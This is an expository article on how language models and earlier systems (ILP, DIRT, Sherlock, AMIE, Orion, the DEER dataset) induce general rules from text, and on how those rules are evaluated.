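# How language models induce general rules from text, and how those rules are judged

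## What it is to induce a rule from text

Rule induction from text is the task of reading statements about particular cases and writing a general rule that covers those cases and others not in the text. Philosophers have discussed this kind of inference since Aristotle, and since late 2022 researchers have also set it as a task for language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage word by word, so they can take evidence and produce rules in plain English. In this research, a *fact* is a statement about particular cases that serves as evidence, and a *rule* is a general statement, usually of the form "if A, then probably B".

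*Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) presents DEER, an early dataset of such facts and rules compiled from existing web text. One entry has three short passages about carnivorous plants. The Venus flytrap catches insects and spiders with a structure at the end of each leaf that is triggered by tiny hairs. Pitcher plants drown their prey in leaves that form a deep cavity of digestive liquid. Sundews hold insects with a sticky secretion from stalked glands. The accompanying rule, which appears in none of the passages, is "If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably has a trapping structure."

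Other tasks that start from the same passages end up elsewhere:

| Task | A possible result | Must it be true if the passages are? |
|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | (Venus flytrap; native to; wetlands in North and South Carolina) | Yes |
| Summarisation | The Venus flytrap, pitcher plants and sundews catch prey with leaf traps, pitfalls and sticky glands. | Yes |
| Deduction | At least 194 species of plant are carnivorous. | Yes |
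| Abduction | These plants grow in poor soil and get from insects what the soil lacks. | No |
| Induction | If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably has a trapping structure. | No |

Information extraction turns statements in a text into structured records, here two things and the relation between them. A summary can be worded more freely, but the text must similarly support what it says. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) had human annotators judge whether the underlying sources supported the statements in summaries and other generated text. Deduction may combine statements, such as the size of the sundew genus and the fact that sundews are carnivorous, but if the passages are true, the conclusion must be true as well. Logicians call this relation entailment, and neither induction nor abduction requires it.

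Yang and colleagues take their definition of induction from Flach and Kakas (2000), in *Abductive and Inductive Reasoning*. The conclusion must go beyond the information in the premises, so that the premises cannot prove it (philosophers call such an inference ampliative), and it must apply to instances that the premises do not mention. Unlike the DEER rule, the sentence "All three of these carnivorous plants have trapping structures" fails both conditions, although it looks like a generalisation. A reader can confirm it by checking each passage, and it covers no fourth plant. Without the restriction to these three, it would cover every carnivorous plant, including species that no botanist has yet described.

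### What "more general" means

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues call a conclusion "more general" than a premise when it has a wider scope and can entail the premise. In their example, the premise is that cats and dogs are good company for humans. A more general rule might be that mammals, domesticated animals, or four-legged animals are good company. All three rules cover cats and dogs, but the first also covers tigers, the second hens, and the third crocodiles.

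So a general statement is easy to produce, and its generality is no guide to whether it is true. In a second example from the same appendix, Yang and colleagues start with the fact that the Sun rises and sets every day and offer two more general statements, that the Earth rotates and that the Earth is the king of the universe. Both count as more general because either would also explain why other stars move across the sky.

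The requirement that a rule entail its facts fits poorly with the word "probably" in DEER's own rules. If every carnivorous plant has a trap, the Venus flytrap must have one, but if carnivorous plants *probably* have traps, this is only likely, since the flytrap could be an exception. It is also harder to say when a hedged rule is wrong, because a counterexample or two doesn't refute it.

Someone who reads the three passages and predicts only that the bladderwort has a trap has also gone beyond the evidence, which counts as induction on a broad definition. Yang and colleagues would call the prediction one more fact, and they reserve "rule" for a conclusion general enough to cover the facts it came from.

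### The border with abduction

Abduction is the kind of inference hardest to distinguish from induction. It infers an explanation, and people still cite the form that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave it: a surprising fact is observed; if some hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, it is surprising that a plant should eat insects, but it would be much less surprising if the soil were short of nitrogen. *The digestive systems of carnivorous plants* (Freund, Graus and colleagues, 2022) gives that explanation, though biologists have long debated whether carnivory is instead a defence against plant-eating animals. The passages in DEER do not settle that debate.

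Induction and abduction look identical in their logical properties. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, lists both as ampliative and as defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion. They differ in what they add to the evidence. *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who finds a white ball in a bag. Induction might lead to the conclusion that all the balls in the bag are white, which extends a known property to unseen balls. Abduction might lead to the conclusion that someone put the white ball there, which adds an unseen circumstance about the ball already found. Kakas and Flach make a similar distinction in *Abduction and Induction in Artificial Intelligence*, where abduction reasons from effects to possible causes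 and induction learns general rules, but they offer this only as "a first approximation".

The distinction between induction and abduction is not sharp. DEER's appendix presents the Earth's rotation as an induced rule, but this is a claim about a single body and supplies a cause, so it looks at least as much like abduction. Some philosophers have treated ordinary induction as a special case of inferring the best explanation, while others have defined induction so broadly that it includes abduction.

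Surveys also differ in what they call "induction". *From Reasoning to Learning*, a 2025 survey of rule learning with language models, follows Peirce in using "abduction" for generating a hypothesis, "deduction" for applying it and "induction" for validating it. In those terms, a model that reads the three plant passages and writes the DEER rule is performing abduction. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common definition, in which induction is the step from the particular to the general.

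### Checking against the text

At least in principle, anyone can reread a passage to settle whether it asserts something. *PAGR* (2026), a framework for grounding language models' output in sources, separates this from whether a model *believes* that the passage asserts it, which is a fact about the model and needs an independent check.

Software is still bad at citing the right place in a text, even when there is a correct place to find. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test on business documents, gave credit only when a system returned both the correct value and a correct citation for it. The best score for citing the exact words was 46.4% on F1, a measure that combines how many of a system's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. The same system scored 84.9% when citing the correct page was enough.

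Text can count against an induced rule but cannot establish it. If the rule is that all carnivorous plants have traps, a passage describing one with no means of catching anything would count against it. But passages about three carnivorous plants with traps don't show whether a fourth has one. Someone has to look at that plant to find out.

Extraction allows a little inference. For example, an extractor might read that John managed to open the door and record that John opened it. *WiRe57* (2018), a hand-annotated benchmark, includes such a record but marks it as inferred and does not penalize a system for missing it. *BenchIE^FL* (2024) accepts some inferred facts, provided they are true whenever the sentence is true. Even this permissive version of extraction accepts only what the sentence entails, while induction draws conclusions that go beyond it.

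This is why the same sentence can be a mistake in one task and the right answer in another. *ODKE+* (2025) extracts facts from open text, uses a language model to decide whether the context explicitly supports each one, and discards those that fail. This check is meant to catch "overgeneralized or inferred responses". Given the three plant passages, a filter like that should reject the DEER rule, and rightly, because a database of what sources assert should not contain it. In induction, by contrast, a conclusion that the source already states fails the first condition of the definition.

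An evaluator who only looks for a supporting sentence therefore cannot tell an induced rule from a fabrication, since both lack one. They differ in the evidence behind them and in what the writer claims about the source. If a model reports that the first passage places the Venus flytrap in Georgia, it misreports the passage, and a reader can find the error by rereading it. If it writes that carnivorous plants probably flower at night, the claim is phrased as a rule, but the passages contain no evidence about flowering. The DEER rule is supported by three cases that a reader can name. But a model that presented even that rule as a quotation from the pitcher-plant passage would be fabricating, whether or not the rule is true.

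*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2025) scored how well scientific literature and a structured database of known facts supported the rationales that language models gave for their hypotheses. Groups of hypotheses with better-supported rationales contained a higher proportion of true ones. This is a correlation, and a hypothesis can be false even when every detail of its rationale is sound.

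### Many rules for the same facts

The plant passages are also consistent with many other rules. Carnivorous plants might all trap their prey with their leaves, or they might all grow in wetlands, as the flytrap does (the other two passages do not mention habitat). The DEER rule could also be reversed, so that if a plant traps insects, then it is probably carnivorous. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and only further evidence, or some preference the reader already has, can reduce the number of candidate rules.

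According to Freund and colleagues, every carnivorous plant known in 2022 caught its prey with modified leaves except *Triantha*, which has sticky traps only on its flower stalks. The leaf rule therefore holds with an exception, which the word "probably" allows for. The reversed rule fits the three passages equally well but is much less accurate. Sticky hairs occur on what may be thousands of plant species, and some of those plants trap insects mainly as a defence and are not carnivorous.

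*Identification of carnivory in the flowering plant Saxifraga via multidisciplinary evidence* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer case, *Saxifraga candelabrum*, an alpine herb of southwest China. Mature plants carried an average of 71 trapped insects. When the researchers fed the plants fruit flies labelled with a rare form of nitrogen, the nitrogen turned up in the plants' tissue. The species grows in seasonally dry rock crevices at 2,500 to 3,300 metres, so it contradicts any rule that all carnivorous plants live in wetlands and swamps, but a rule that most of them do is still correct. It traps insects with sticky hairs, as the DEER rule predicts.

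That success is weaker evidence for the DEER rule than it seems, because a new case tests a rule only to the extent that the rule could have failed. Catching prey is part of the definition of a carnivorous plant, so a species with no way of catching anything could never have been a counterexample. The DEER rule therefore had little chance of failing, while the leaf rule had a real one and failed on *Triantha*. A reader who has only the three passages and does not know the definition still reaches the DEER rule by induction.

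Chen and colleagues illustrate the non-uniqueness of induction with the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, for which they accept both (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) as correct. This is a weak illustration because the two formulas agree for every whole number n, so they are the same rule in two notations. Non-uniqueness causes trouble when different rules agree on all the evidence so far but disagree on later cases.

David Hume argued in 1739 that nobody can justify inference from the observed to the unobserved without circular reasoning, because the claim that such inferences will keep working is itself such an inference. In the twentieth century Nelson Goodman added a puzzle about which generalisations to make. Given some future date, a thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before that date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence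 fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that emeralds not observed before the date are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

A rule of this sort for the plants would be that a carnivorous plant has a trap if somebody described it before 2022, and otherwise has none. It fits the three passages, but nobody would propose it. Mentioning a date isn't enough to disqualify the rule, because, as Goodman argued, a speaker who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Readers rule out such candidates using assumptions they bring to the text. In a language model, the assumptions it relies on for unseen cases are called its inductive bias, and they depend on its design and training. Two models can read the same facts correctly and still induce different but reasonable rules, which is a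 problem for every measure of validity that compares an answer with a single reference rule.

### When the text already contains the rule

If the plant example had a fourth passage containing the sentence "Carnivorous plants trap their prey," a model could produce the rule by copying that sentence, which is extraction rather than induction. Some cases in DEER are close to this. Yang and colleagues report that 60% of its rules are more general, in at least one respect, than any single fact they are paired with. The other 40% come with facts that are already general, some of them philosophers' mottos that the rule only restates more plainly. When Yang and colleagues graded rules that models had generated, they gave a rule that copied an already general statement one point out of two for generality.

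The boundary is a matter of degree. The sundew passage covers a whole genus, so it is both a generalisation about individual plants and a particular fact about carnivorous ones. A language model was also very likely trained on an encyclopedia article about carnivorous plants before it was given the passages. It may produce the DEER rule by generalising from the three cases or by recalling a sentence from its training data, and the rule is the same either way.

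## Rules mined from extracted facts, 2001 to 2021

For two decades before anyone gave this task to a language model, researchers induced rules from text in two stages. One program reduced sentences to a simple structured form, and a second searched the output for regularities. The resulting rules were logical formulas or phrases with gaps, and a person had to translate them into ordinary English.

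### Inductive logic programming

For the second stage there was already a method. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning, founded in 1991, in which programs learn logical rules from examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce it with a toy problem about four people. The learner gets three inputs. The background knowledge says that Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, that Claire and Dave are estate agents, and that Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. The positive examples list who is happy (only Alice), and the negative examples list who is not (Bob, Claire and Dave). The output is a rule that, together with the background knowledge, entails as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible:

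happy(A) ← lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)

The rule "A is happy if A builds Lego and enjoys Lego" is a Horn clause. The conditions in a Horn clause, joined by "and", form its body, and the single conclusion is its head.

The negative examples exclude rules that are too general. Without Claire, "anyone who enjoys Lego is happy" would fit the data just as well, and with no negative examples, "everyone is happy" would too.

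To use inductive logic programming (ILP) on the three passages about carnivorous plants, someone would first have to rewrite them as facts such as has_trap(flytrap), with exactly one name for each thing. Text also seldom includes negative examples. All three plants have traps, so "everything has a trap" would fit the facts as well as the DEER rule does. ILP systems usually fill such gaps with the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the data do not state as false. This is harmless for a complete table of four people. Applied to the plant passages, it would imply that pitcher plants and sundews never grow in wetlands, because only the flytrap passage mentions a habitat.

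Most ILP systems need data in what Cropper and Dumančić call "perfect symbolic form", and most also assume error-free background knowledge. ILP did well where scientists could meet those conditions. It suits drug design, for instance, because chemists can easily describe a molecule as relations between atoms and ILP can learn from few examples. A machine called the Robot Scientist used ILP to propose hypotheses about yeast genes, then designed and ran the experiments to test them.

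### DIRT

*Discovery of Inference Rules for Question Answering* (Lin and Pantel, 2001) presented DIRT (Discovery of Inference Rules from Text) to help programs answer questions. If someone asks who is the author of the "Star Spangled Banner", and a newspaper says that Francis Scott Key wrote it, the program can find the answer only if it has a rule connecting "X wrote Y" with "X is the author of Y". DIRT found such rules without hand-written facts or negative examples.

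DIRT looks for such rules with an old idea from linguistics, the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words found in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. People accept, assign and avoid both duties and responsibilities, so the two words probably mean something similar. Lin and Pantel extended the idea from words to phrases with two gaps. They ran a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, over about a gigabyte of newspaper text, and collected 231,000 different phrases that connect two nouns. For each phrase, DIRT counted which nouns filled the X gap and which filled the Y gap. Here are some of the fillers for two of the phrases:

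| Phrase | Some fillers of X | Some fillers of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X finds a solution to Y | commission, committee, government, he, legislator, sheriff | strike, civil war, crisis, problem, budget deficit, dispute |
| X solves Y | committee, government, he, petition, researcher, sheriff | problem, crisis, mystery, woe, crime, murder |

The X gaps have "committee", "government", "he" and "sheriff" in common, and the Y gaps have "crisis" and "problem". These overlaps don't all count equally. Almost any verb can have "he" as its subject, so sharing "he" is weak evidence that two phrases are alike, while sharing "sheriff" is better evidence. DIRT therefore weights each filler by its mutual information with the phrase, written *mi*, which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. The similarity of two gaps is the weight of the fillers they share, divided by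 the weight of all their fillers:

sim = Σ<sub>shared w</sub> [mi₁(w) + mi₂(w)] / [Σ<sub>all w in 1</sub> mi₁(w) + Σ<sub>all w in 2</sub> mi₂(w)]

The similarity of two whole phrases is then √(sim<sub>X</sub> × sim<sub>Y</sub>), which is zero if one gap has no match, even if the other matches perfectly.

DIRT compares the words that fill the X gaps of two phrases, and separately those that fill the Y gaps, but it does not record which X occurred with which Y. It can therefore rate two phrases as similar even if they never linked the same pair of words. Lin and Pantel noticed that, as a result, "X asks Y" came out as similar to "Y asks X", because people and organisations fill both gaps.

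The fifty phrases that DIRT ranked closest to "X solves Y" include "X resolves Y", "X irons out Y" and "X comes to grip with Y". Lin and Pantel marked eight of the fifty as wrong, among them "X creates Y". They left "X worsens Y" and "X makes Y worse" unmarked, although they acknowledge in their conclusion that opposites often get high scores. The method cannot avoid this, because people can also worsen most of the things they solve.

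They also tested DIRT on phrases taken from the questions of a question-answering competition. They used a lenient standard, counting a similar phrase as correct if a sentence containing it might answer the question. Accuracy among the top forty results ranged from 92.5% for "X manufactures Y" to zero for the phrases from three of the questions. For one of these questions, "What debts did Qintex group leave?", DIRT found only phrases about travel, such as "X flees Y".

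Szpektor, Shnarch and Dagan (2007), in *Instance-based Evaluation of Entailment Rule Acquisition*, measured the rules more strictly. They first tried the usual method of showing judges a rule by itself and asking whether it was correct, but the judges disagreed too often. One judge, for example, did not think of religious holidays, the context in which "if X observes Y, then X celebrates Y" is correct. They then gave the judges up to fifteen real sentences for each rule and asked whether the conclusion followed from each. A rule passed if it held in at least 80% of them. Agreement rose to a level that statisticians regard as substantial.

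By this standard, between 18.6% and 30.5% of DIRT's rules were correct. The lower figure treats sentences where a rule was out of place as counting against it, and the higher figure leaves them out. For example, "if X acquires Y, then X buys Y" was out of place in a sentence about students who had acquired a new language. DIRT also gives no direction for its rules, which turned out to be a serious gap because only 20% to 25% of the correct pairs of phrases from DIRT and a similar system worked both ways. Whoever acquires a thing owns it, but people own many things that they did not acquire in that sense. When Szpektor and colleagues accepted a pair if the rule worked in either direction, the figures rose to between 27.3% and 44%.

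The correct rules were also hard to use. Dinu and Wang's *Inference Rules for Recognizing Textual Entailment* looked for them in a standard collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one text entails another. Applied as defined, with the same nouns in both gaps, DIRT's rules covered about 2% of the pairs. Dinu and Wang did remove many of the rules that equated opposites, by deleting every rule that linked two words listed as antonyms in a dictionary database. In a sample of 200 deleted rules, 92% were wrong, such as the one equating "X right about Y" with "X wrong about Y". In 2007, Pantel himself wrote of the "disappointing results" of such collections in applications. His paper with Bhagat and colleagues, *ISP*, tried to add to each rule the kinds of noun it applies to.

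Many of DIRT's best rules are also about wording. For example, anyone who knows English knows that solving a problem means finding a solution to it, without needing evidence about who solved what. DIRT also cannot combine two facts to infer a third.

### Sherlock

*Learning First-Order Horn Clauses from Web Text* (Schoenmackers, Etzioni and colleagues, 2010) describes Sherlock, an ILP system adapted to the web that could combine facts. Its facts come from TextRunner, an information extraction program that turns sentences on web pages into triples such as IsBasedIn(Apple, Cupertino). TextRunner has no fixed list of relations, so it can cover any subject, but its output violates nearly every assumption of classical ILP. Some of the triples are wrong, most true facts are missing, the same name can stand for several things, and there are no negative examples.

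Sherlock first sorts things into classes. It searches web pages for patterns like "cities such as Toronto", which yielded 29 million pairs of a thing and a class. Cleaning reduced these to 1.1 million pairs in 156 classes. The patterns produce predictable errors, such as classing Canada as a city because of the phrase "Toronto, Canada and other cities", so for each thing Sherlock discards the classes in which it seldom appears. If a name is truly ambiguous, Sherlock keeps the proportions. New York, for example, appeared as a city 40% of the time and as a state 35% of the time.

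Sherlock next works out which classes each relation connects. The triple about Apple is some evidence that fruit can be based in cities. Sherlock drops combinations like this if they are rare, or if they occur less than about 7.4 times as often as expected by chance. This left roughly 10,000 typed relations, such as IsBasedIn(Company, City).

Finally, Sherlock takes each typed relation as a head and generates every Horn clause with one or two conditions that correctly predicts at least two known facts. From 250,000 distinct facts it generated 5 million candidates, including this one:

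IsHeadquarteredIn(Company, State) ← IsBasedIn(Company, City), IsLocatedIn(City, State)

If one page states that a company is based in Dallas and another states that Dallas is in Texas, the rule implies that the company has its headquarters in Texas. But most of the 5 million candidate rules were useless, and Sherlock had to find the good ones without negative examples.

### Why missing facts mislead

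Rule miners usually rank candidates by two numbers. The *support* of a rule is how many of its predictions are already among the known facts, and its *confidence* is the share of its predictions that are. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a long survey of knowledge bases (large structured collections of facts), has a small example that shows what can go wrong. The rule is that if x is married to y, and x is the mother of z, then y is the father of z. The knowledge base contains three married couples and their five children, so the rule makes five predictions:

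| Predicted father and child | In the knowledge base? |
|---|---|
| Elvis, Lisa | Yes |
| Barack, Malia | No |
| Barack, Sasha | No |
| Charles, William | Yes |
| Charles, Harry | No |

The rule has a support of 2 and a confidence of only 2/5, even though all five predictions are true, because nobody has entered three of the facts. The problem is much bigger with web text, because web pages omit most true facts and the extractor misses many of those they include.

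Sherlock uses *statistical relevance*, a comparison that the philosopher Wesley Salmon published in 1971, rather than absolute confidence. A body is statistically relevant to a head if the head is much more probable when the body holds than in general, or p(head | body) ≫ p(head), and no simpler body does about as well. The second test removes conditions that contribute nothing.

The following numbers are invented to show how this works for the headquarters rule. Each row counts pairs of a company and a state.

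| Condition | Pairs that meet it | Pairs with an extracted headquarters fact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| The company is based in some city | 50,000 | 60 | 0.12% |
| Some city is located in the state | 80,000 | 96 | 0.12% |
| The company is based in a city located in the state | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The rule passes both tests even though its confidence is only 5%, because that is fifty times the general rate and far above the rate for either condition alone. If a longer rule also required the company to have a chairman and confidence stayed at 5%, the longer rule would fail the second test, and Sherlock would keep the shorter one.

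The comparison works because missing facts affect both sides. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 companies in the last row have their headquarters in the state, but the extractor found only one in sixteen of these facts. If it also found one in sixteen everywhere else, every share in the table is too low by the same factor, and the ratios between them are correct. The method is less reliable when facts are missing unevenly, for instance if web pages mention headquarters mainly for companies in large cities.

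Small counts can produce a high ratio by luck, so Sherlock also requires the difference to be statistically significant. Sherlock accepted about 180,000 rules with either requirement alone. With both, it accepted about 31,000, though it accepted none for half of the relations.

Schoenmackers and colleagues judged these rules together, by the facts inferred from them, because they considered a rule's quality too vague to assess outside a particular use. They ran the rules through a second program, Holmes, which infers new facts and estimates each one's probability, and then checked samples of those facts. At a precision of 0.8, meaning that four facts in five were correct, extraction with the rules gave three times as many facts as extraction alone. Many of the one-condition rules only rephrased a fact that TextRunner had already found, much as DIRT's do. Allowing two conditions raised the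 number of correct facts by a further 30%, including some that no page in the collection stated.

About a third of the errors came from ambiguous names, such as the Vancouvers in Canada and in Washington State. Another third came from mistakes in extraction. The remaining errors came from bad rules, such as this one:

IsBasedIn(Company, City) ← IsBasedIn(Company, Country), CapitalOf(City, Country)

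This puts every German company in Berlin, including Volkswagen, which is based in Wolfsburg. Another learned rule in the paper's sample is that any writer born in a capital city returns to that city's country. Sherlock accepted rules like these because they are right more often than chance. Capitals have more than their share of companies, so learning that a company is German makes Berlin a more likely location than before, though it may still be unlikely. Statistical relevance shows that A makes B more probable, but a rule of the form "if A, then probably B" also requires B to be likely given A. Without negative examples, Sherlock had little way to distinguish the two.

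Later rule miners mostly worked on knowledge bases, where the facts are cleaner, and handled missing facts differently. AMIE, the best known of them, starts from a head and adds one condition at a time. An extra condition can never increase a rule's support, so once the support falls below a set minimum, AMIE can abandon that rule and every longer version of it. In calculating confidence, it counts a missing fact against a rule only if the knowledge base has some other fact of the same kind about the same subject. The example knowledge base lists one child for Charles, so the absence of Harry counts as an error, but it lists none for Barack, so AMIE ignores Malia and Sasha. The confidence rises from 2/5 to 2/3, which is still too low because Harry is Charles's son. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), another survey, describes the assumption behind this method as a heuristic.

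This measure is still a useful heuristic. According to *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024), it was better than ordinary confidence at identifying rules that made good new predictions, although AMIE's precision on YAGO2, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, was only 30% to 40%. *CLARK* (2026), a system for reasoning over knowledge bases, takes candidate rules from AMIE3, the latest version of AMIE, but treats their confidence as a measure of how reliable they are on the observed facts, not as a probability.

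### Orion

A rule mined from a knowledge base can use only the relations in that knowledge base. By 2021 researchers had found that language models could complete many factual sentences correctly, and some had begun to use the models as knowledge bases with no fixed list of relations. In *Open Rule Induction*, Cui and Chen (2021) used this idea to build a rule miner called Orion.

Some language models already generated rules. The best known was Comet, trained on a large collection of if-then statements written by people, many about everyday social life. Given an event, Comet would complete a statement such as "As a result, PersonX feels …". Cui and Chen objected that models like this were "learning rules from rules". A rule miner such as AMIE finds what many particular cases have in common, whereas Comet imitates the rules in its training data. Those rules had only 23 types of relation, so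 Comet's output was limited to those types.

The objection is sound under Yang and colleagues' definition of induction, because a system that starts from no facts cannot generalise from them. Orion does generalise from particular cases, but it gets them from BART, a language model trained on a large body of text to restore missing passages.

Orion's rules look like DIRT's, with two phrases that each have a gap for x and a gap for y, except that they have a direction. An example is "if x is founder of y, then x is CEO of y". Cui and Chen call the first phrase the premise, r<sub>p</sub>, and the second the hypothesis, r<sub>h</sub>. They score a rule by summing over particular pairs of names, which they call instances:

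P(r<sub>h</sub> | r<sub>p</sub>) = Σ<sub>ins</sub> P(r<sub>h</sub> | ins) × P(ins | r<sub>p</sub>)

Orion finds the second factor by giving BART the sentence "… is founder of …" and having it fill in both blanks, which might produce Steve Jobs and Apple, or Bill Gates and Microsoft. It finds the first factor by giving BART only the two names, as in "Steve Jobs … Apple", and having it fill in the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the only two pairs, that their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and that the probability of BART filling the gap with "is CEO of" is 0.3 for Jobs and 0.2 for Gates. The rule's score is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.26.

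The formula assumes that once the pair is known, the premise adds nothing. This is reasonable for Jobs and Apple, since the model's training text presumably included a great deal about both. For an obscure pair, the premise that one founded the other could easily change the model's prediction.

The score also cannot be read as the share of founders who are CEOs, because it depends on how likely BART is to fill the blank with those words rather than "founded", "left" or any other phrase that fits. Several of these phrases may be true of the same pair. Cui and Chen compare the score to support, and like support, it is best used to rank rules.

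There are too many possible phrases to score them all. The standard shortcut is beam search, which builds a phrase word by word and keeps only the few best beginnings at each step. But a rule needs a phrase that fits many cases fairly well, and running a separate search for each pair can miss such phrases. Suppose BART's most probable phrase for Jobs is "unveiled a computer at" and its most probable for Gates is "wrote software at", each with an invented probability of 0.35. If each search keeps only its single best phrase, both drop "is CEO of". Yet over the two pairs together "is CEO of" scores 0.26, while the other two score 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 and 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. Cui and Chen's *supported beam search* finds phrases like "is CEO of" by keeping one shared list for all the pairs and ranking each possible next word by its total score across them.

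BART also needed further training to fill in the blanks sensibly. Given "Tokyo … Japan", the original model produced "Tokyo Metropolitan Government, Japan, Japan, Tokyo, Japan." Cui and Chen trained two versions of the model on 93.6 million samples from Wikipedia and a collection of books, one to supply names and one to supply the words around them.

OpenRule155, a dataset made to test Orion, contains 155 premises, for which annotators wrote an average of 3.3 hypotheses each. The systems were scored by word overlap with these reference rules. BLEU-1 measures overlap in single words, and BLEU-4 also counts sequences of up to four words.

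| System | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Orion | 45.41 | 1.30 |
| Orion with ordinary beam search | 44.92 | 1.21 |
| Orion without extra training for names | 15.85 | 0.00 |
| Orion without extra training for phrases | 19.17 | 0.07 |
| Comet | 21.58 | 1.04 |
| Plain prompt ("if [premise] then …") | 17.77 | 0.48 |
| Plain prompt, model trained on if-then sentences | 20.95 | 0.86 |

Orion has a large lead in single-word overlap with the reference rules, but nearly all of it depends on the extra training. Supported beam search added only half a point. The comparison with Comet is also somewhat unfair, because every reference rule relates x to y, while Comet often describes x alone. For example, its answers to a premise about a country's foreign relations included "happy". Much of the gap may therefore reflect the form of the answers more than their truth.

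A second test used human judges to compare Orion with two systems that mine rules from knowledge bases, AMIE+ (an improved version of AMIE) and RuLES. Given premises from the rules those systems had found, Orion produced up to 480 rules. The judges accepted about half of them, compared with 55.7% of the 115 rules from AMIE+ and 51.1% of the 47 from RuLES. They only required a rule to be plausible, unambiguous and fluent, and did not check it against new cases. For example, they accepted the rule that a provincial capital is the largest city in its province, which is often true but fails for Quebec.

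Cui and Chen also used Orion's rules as hints for a program that extracts relations from text, in place of hints written by people. Orion's rules scored 76.05 against 76.04 for finding married couples, and 57.68 against 56.92 for finding the causes of diseases. Cui and Chen report this as an improvement, but both differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which suggests that the automatic rules were as good as the handwritten ones. That is still a useful result, because nobody had to write the automatic rules.

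Orion's mistakes and its facts both come from BART's training. From "x is an instance of y", it induced "x is a lower house of y", in the parliamentary sense. Cui and Chen attribute this to the large number of political bodies in the training text, and they suggest using such rules to discover a model's biases. A person who disagrees with one of Sherlock's rules can look up the extracted facts behind it. Orion's pairs of names can also be looked up, but the connection between them comes from whatever BART retained from its training.

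This also means that Orion cannot induce a rule from a particular document. Its input is a single premise, so it cannot be given three passages about plants as evidence. Cui and Chen did try long premises taken from real text. One said that a country, X, had emerged from international isolation and improved its relations with Y, France, Japan, Sweden and India. They present Orion's five hypotheses as valid rules. One of them, that X has a long history of diplomatic relations with Y, is at least close to the subject. Another is that X has been the largest exporter of uranium to Y, though the premise does not mention uranium or exports.

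## Rules in plain language from facts in plain language, 2022

In *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (December 2022), Yang and colleagues asked language models to read several passages of ordinary English and write the rule those passages support, without translating anything into logic. Orion could not do this. The final version of the paper, published in March 2024, added more test rules and results for a newer model.

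### Why they gave up formal logic

Yang and colleagues trace three weaknesses of inductive logic programming (ILP) to its use of logical symbols. First, somebody has to turn the text into symbols. Second, the rules must satisfy every fact, so one mislabelled fact can ruin them. Third, an ILP system treats "be able to", "be capable of" and "has the capability of" as three unrelated relations unless somebody declares them equal. A language model accepts raw text and usually treats the three phrases alike. Yang and colleagues also expected a language model's background knowledge to make it less sensitive to errors in the input.

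The complaint about errors is a little unfair, because Sherlock had shown that a system can use logic without requiring a rule to fit every fact.

Plain English also makes rules harder to check, which accounts for much of the paper's design. A program can run a Horn clause over a table of facts and count the correct predictions. But a person or another model has to read and judge a rule like "If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably has a trapping structure."

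Most earlier text tasks called induction did not require a program to state a rule. CLUTRR, which Sinha and colleagues released in 2019, consists of short stories about families, each with a question about how two characters are related. If a story mentions that Ann took her son Tom to the zoo, and that Tom bought his daughter Sue an ice cream, the right answer is that Ann is Sue's grandmother. A program that learns to answer such questions has in some sense learned the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, but it never has to write the rule down and is scored only on its answers. Yang and colleagues add that many of the stories contain everything needed to prove the answer, which makes the task closer to deduction.

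Other work did not produce general rules in plain language. One line of research predicts relations between things that were absent from the training data, which goes from particular cases to other particular cases. A 2021 system by Yang and Deng (a different Yang) produced general rules, but in what Yang and colleagues call "quasi-natural language", and a symbolic program did the reasoning.

### How DEER was made

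DEER contains 1,200 pairs of a rule and a fact, but only 200 different rules. Each rule has three paragraphs from different web pages, plus a short version of each paragraph with only its core sentences, so the 1,200 pairs rest on 600 passages. The subjects are zoology, botany, geology, astronomy, history and physics. Every rule fills in one of four templates, which correspond to common forms in formal logic:

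- If __, then __.
- There exists __, which __.
- If __ and __, then __.
- If __ or __, then __.

The second template is an odd choice for a dataset of induction, because it can be filled by deduction. *On the Fluid Intelligence Evaluation for LLMs* (2025) reprints an item that uses it, in which one fact is that crabs generally have a thick exoskeleton and another is that lobsters are invertebrates with a hard one. A natural way to fill the template is "There exists an animal, which has a hard exoskeleton." This follows deductively from the fact about lobsters and contains less information. Yang and colleagues themselves say that copying the contents of a fact is acceptable for this template.

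The logical version, ∃x (condition(x) ⇒ conclusion), is even weaker than the English template because it doesn't require anything to meet the condition. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so a single stone is enough to make "there is an x such that if x is a crab, then x can fly" true.

One expert wrote nearly all the rules, though 22 in the final test set were inspired by the language model GPT-3.5. Annotators then searched the web for existing text that supported each rule. Each fact had to contain enough information that the full rule could be induced from it alone. Four graduate students checked samples of the data and judged that 95.5% met this standard.

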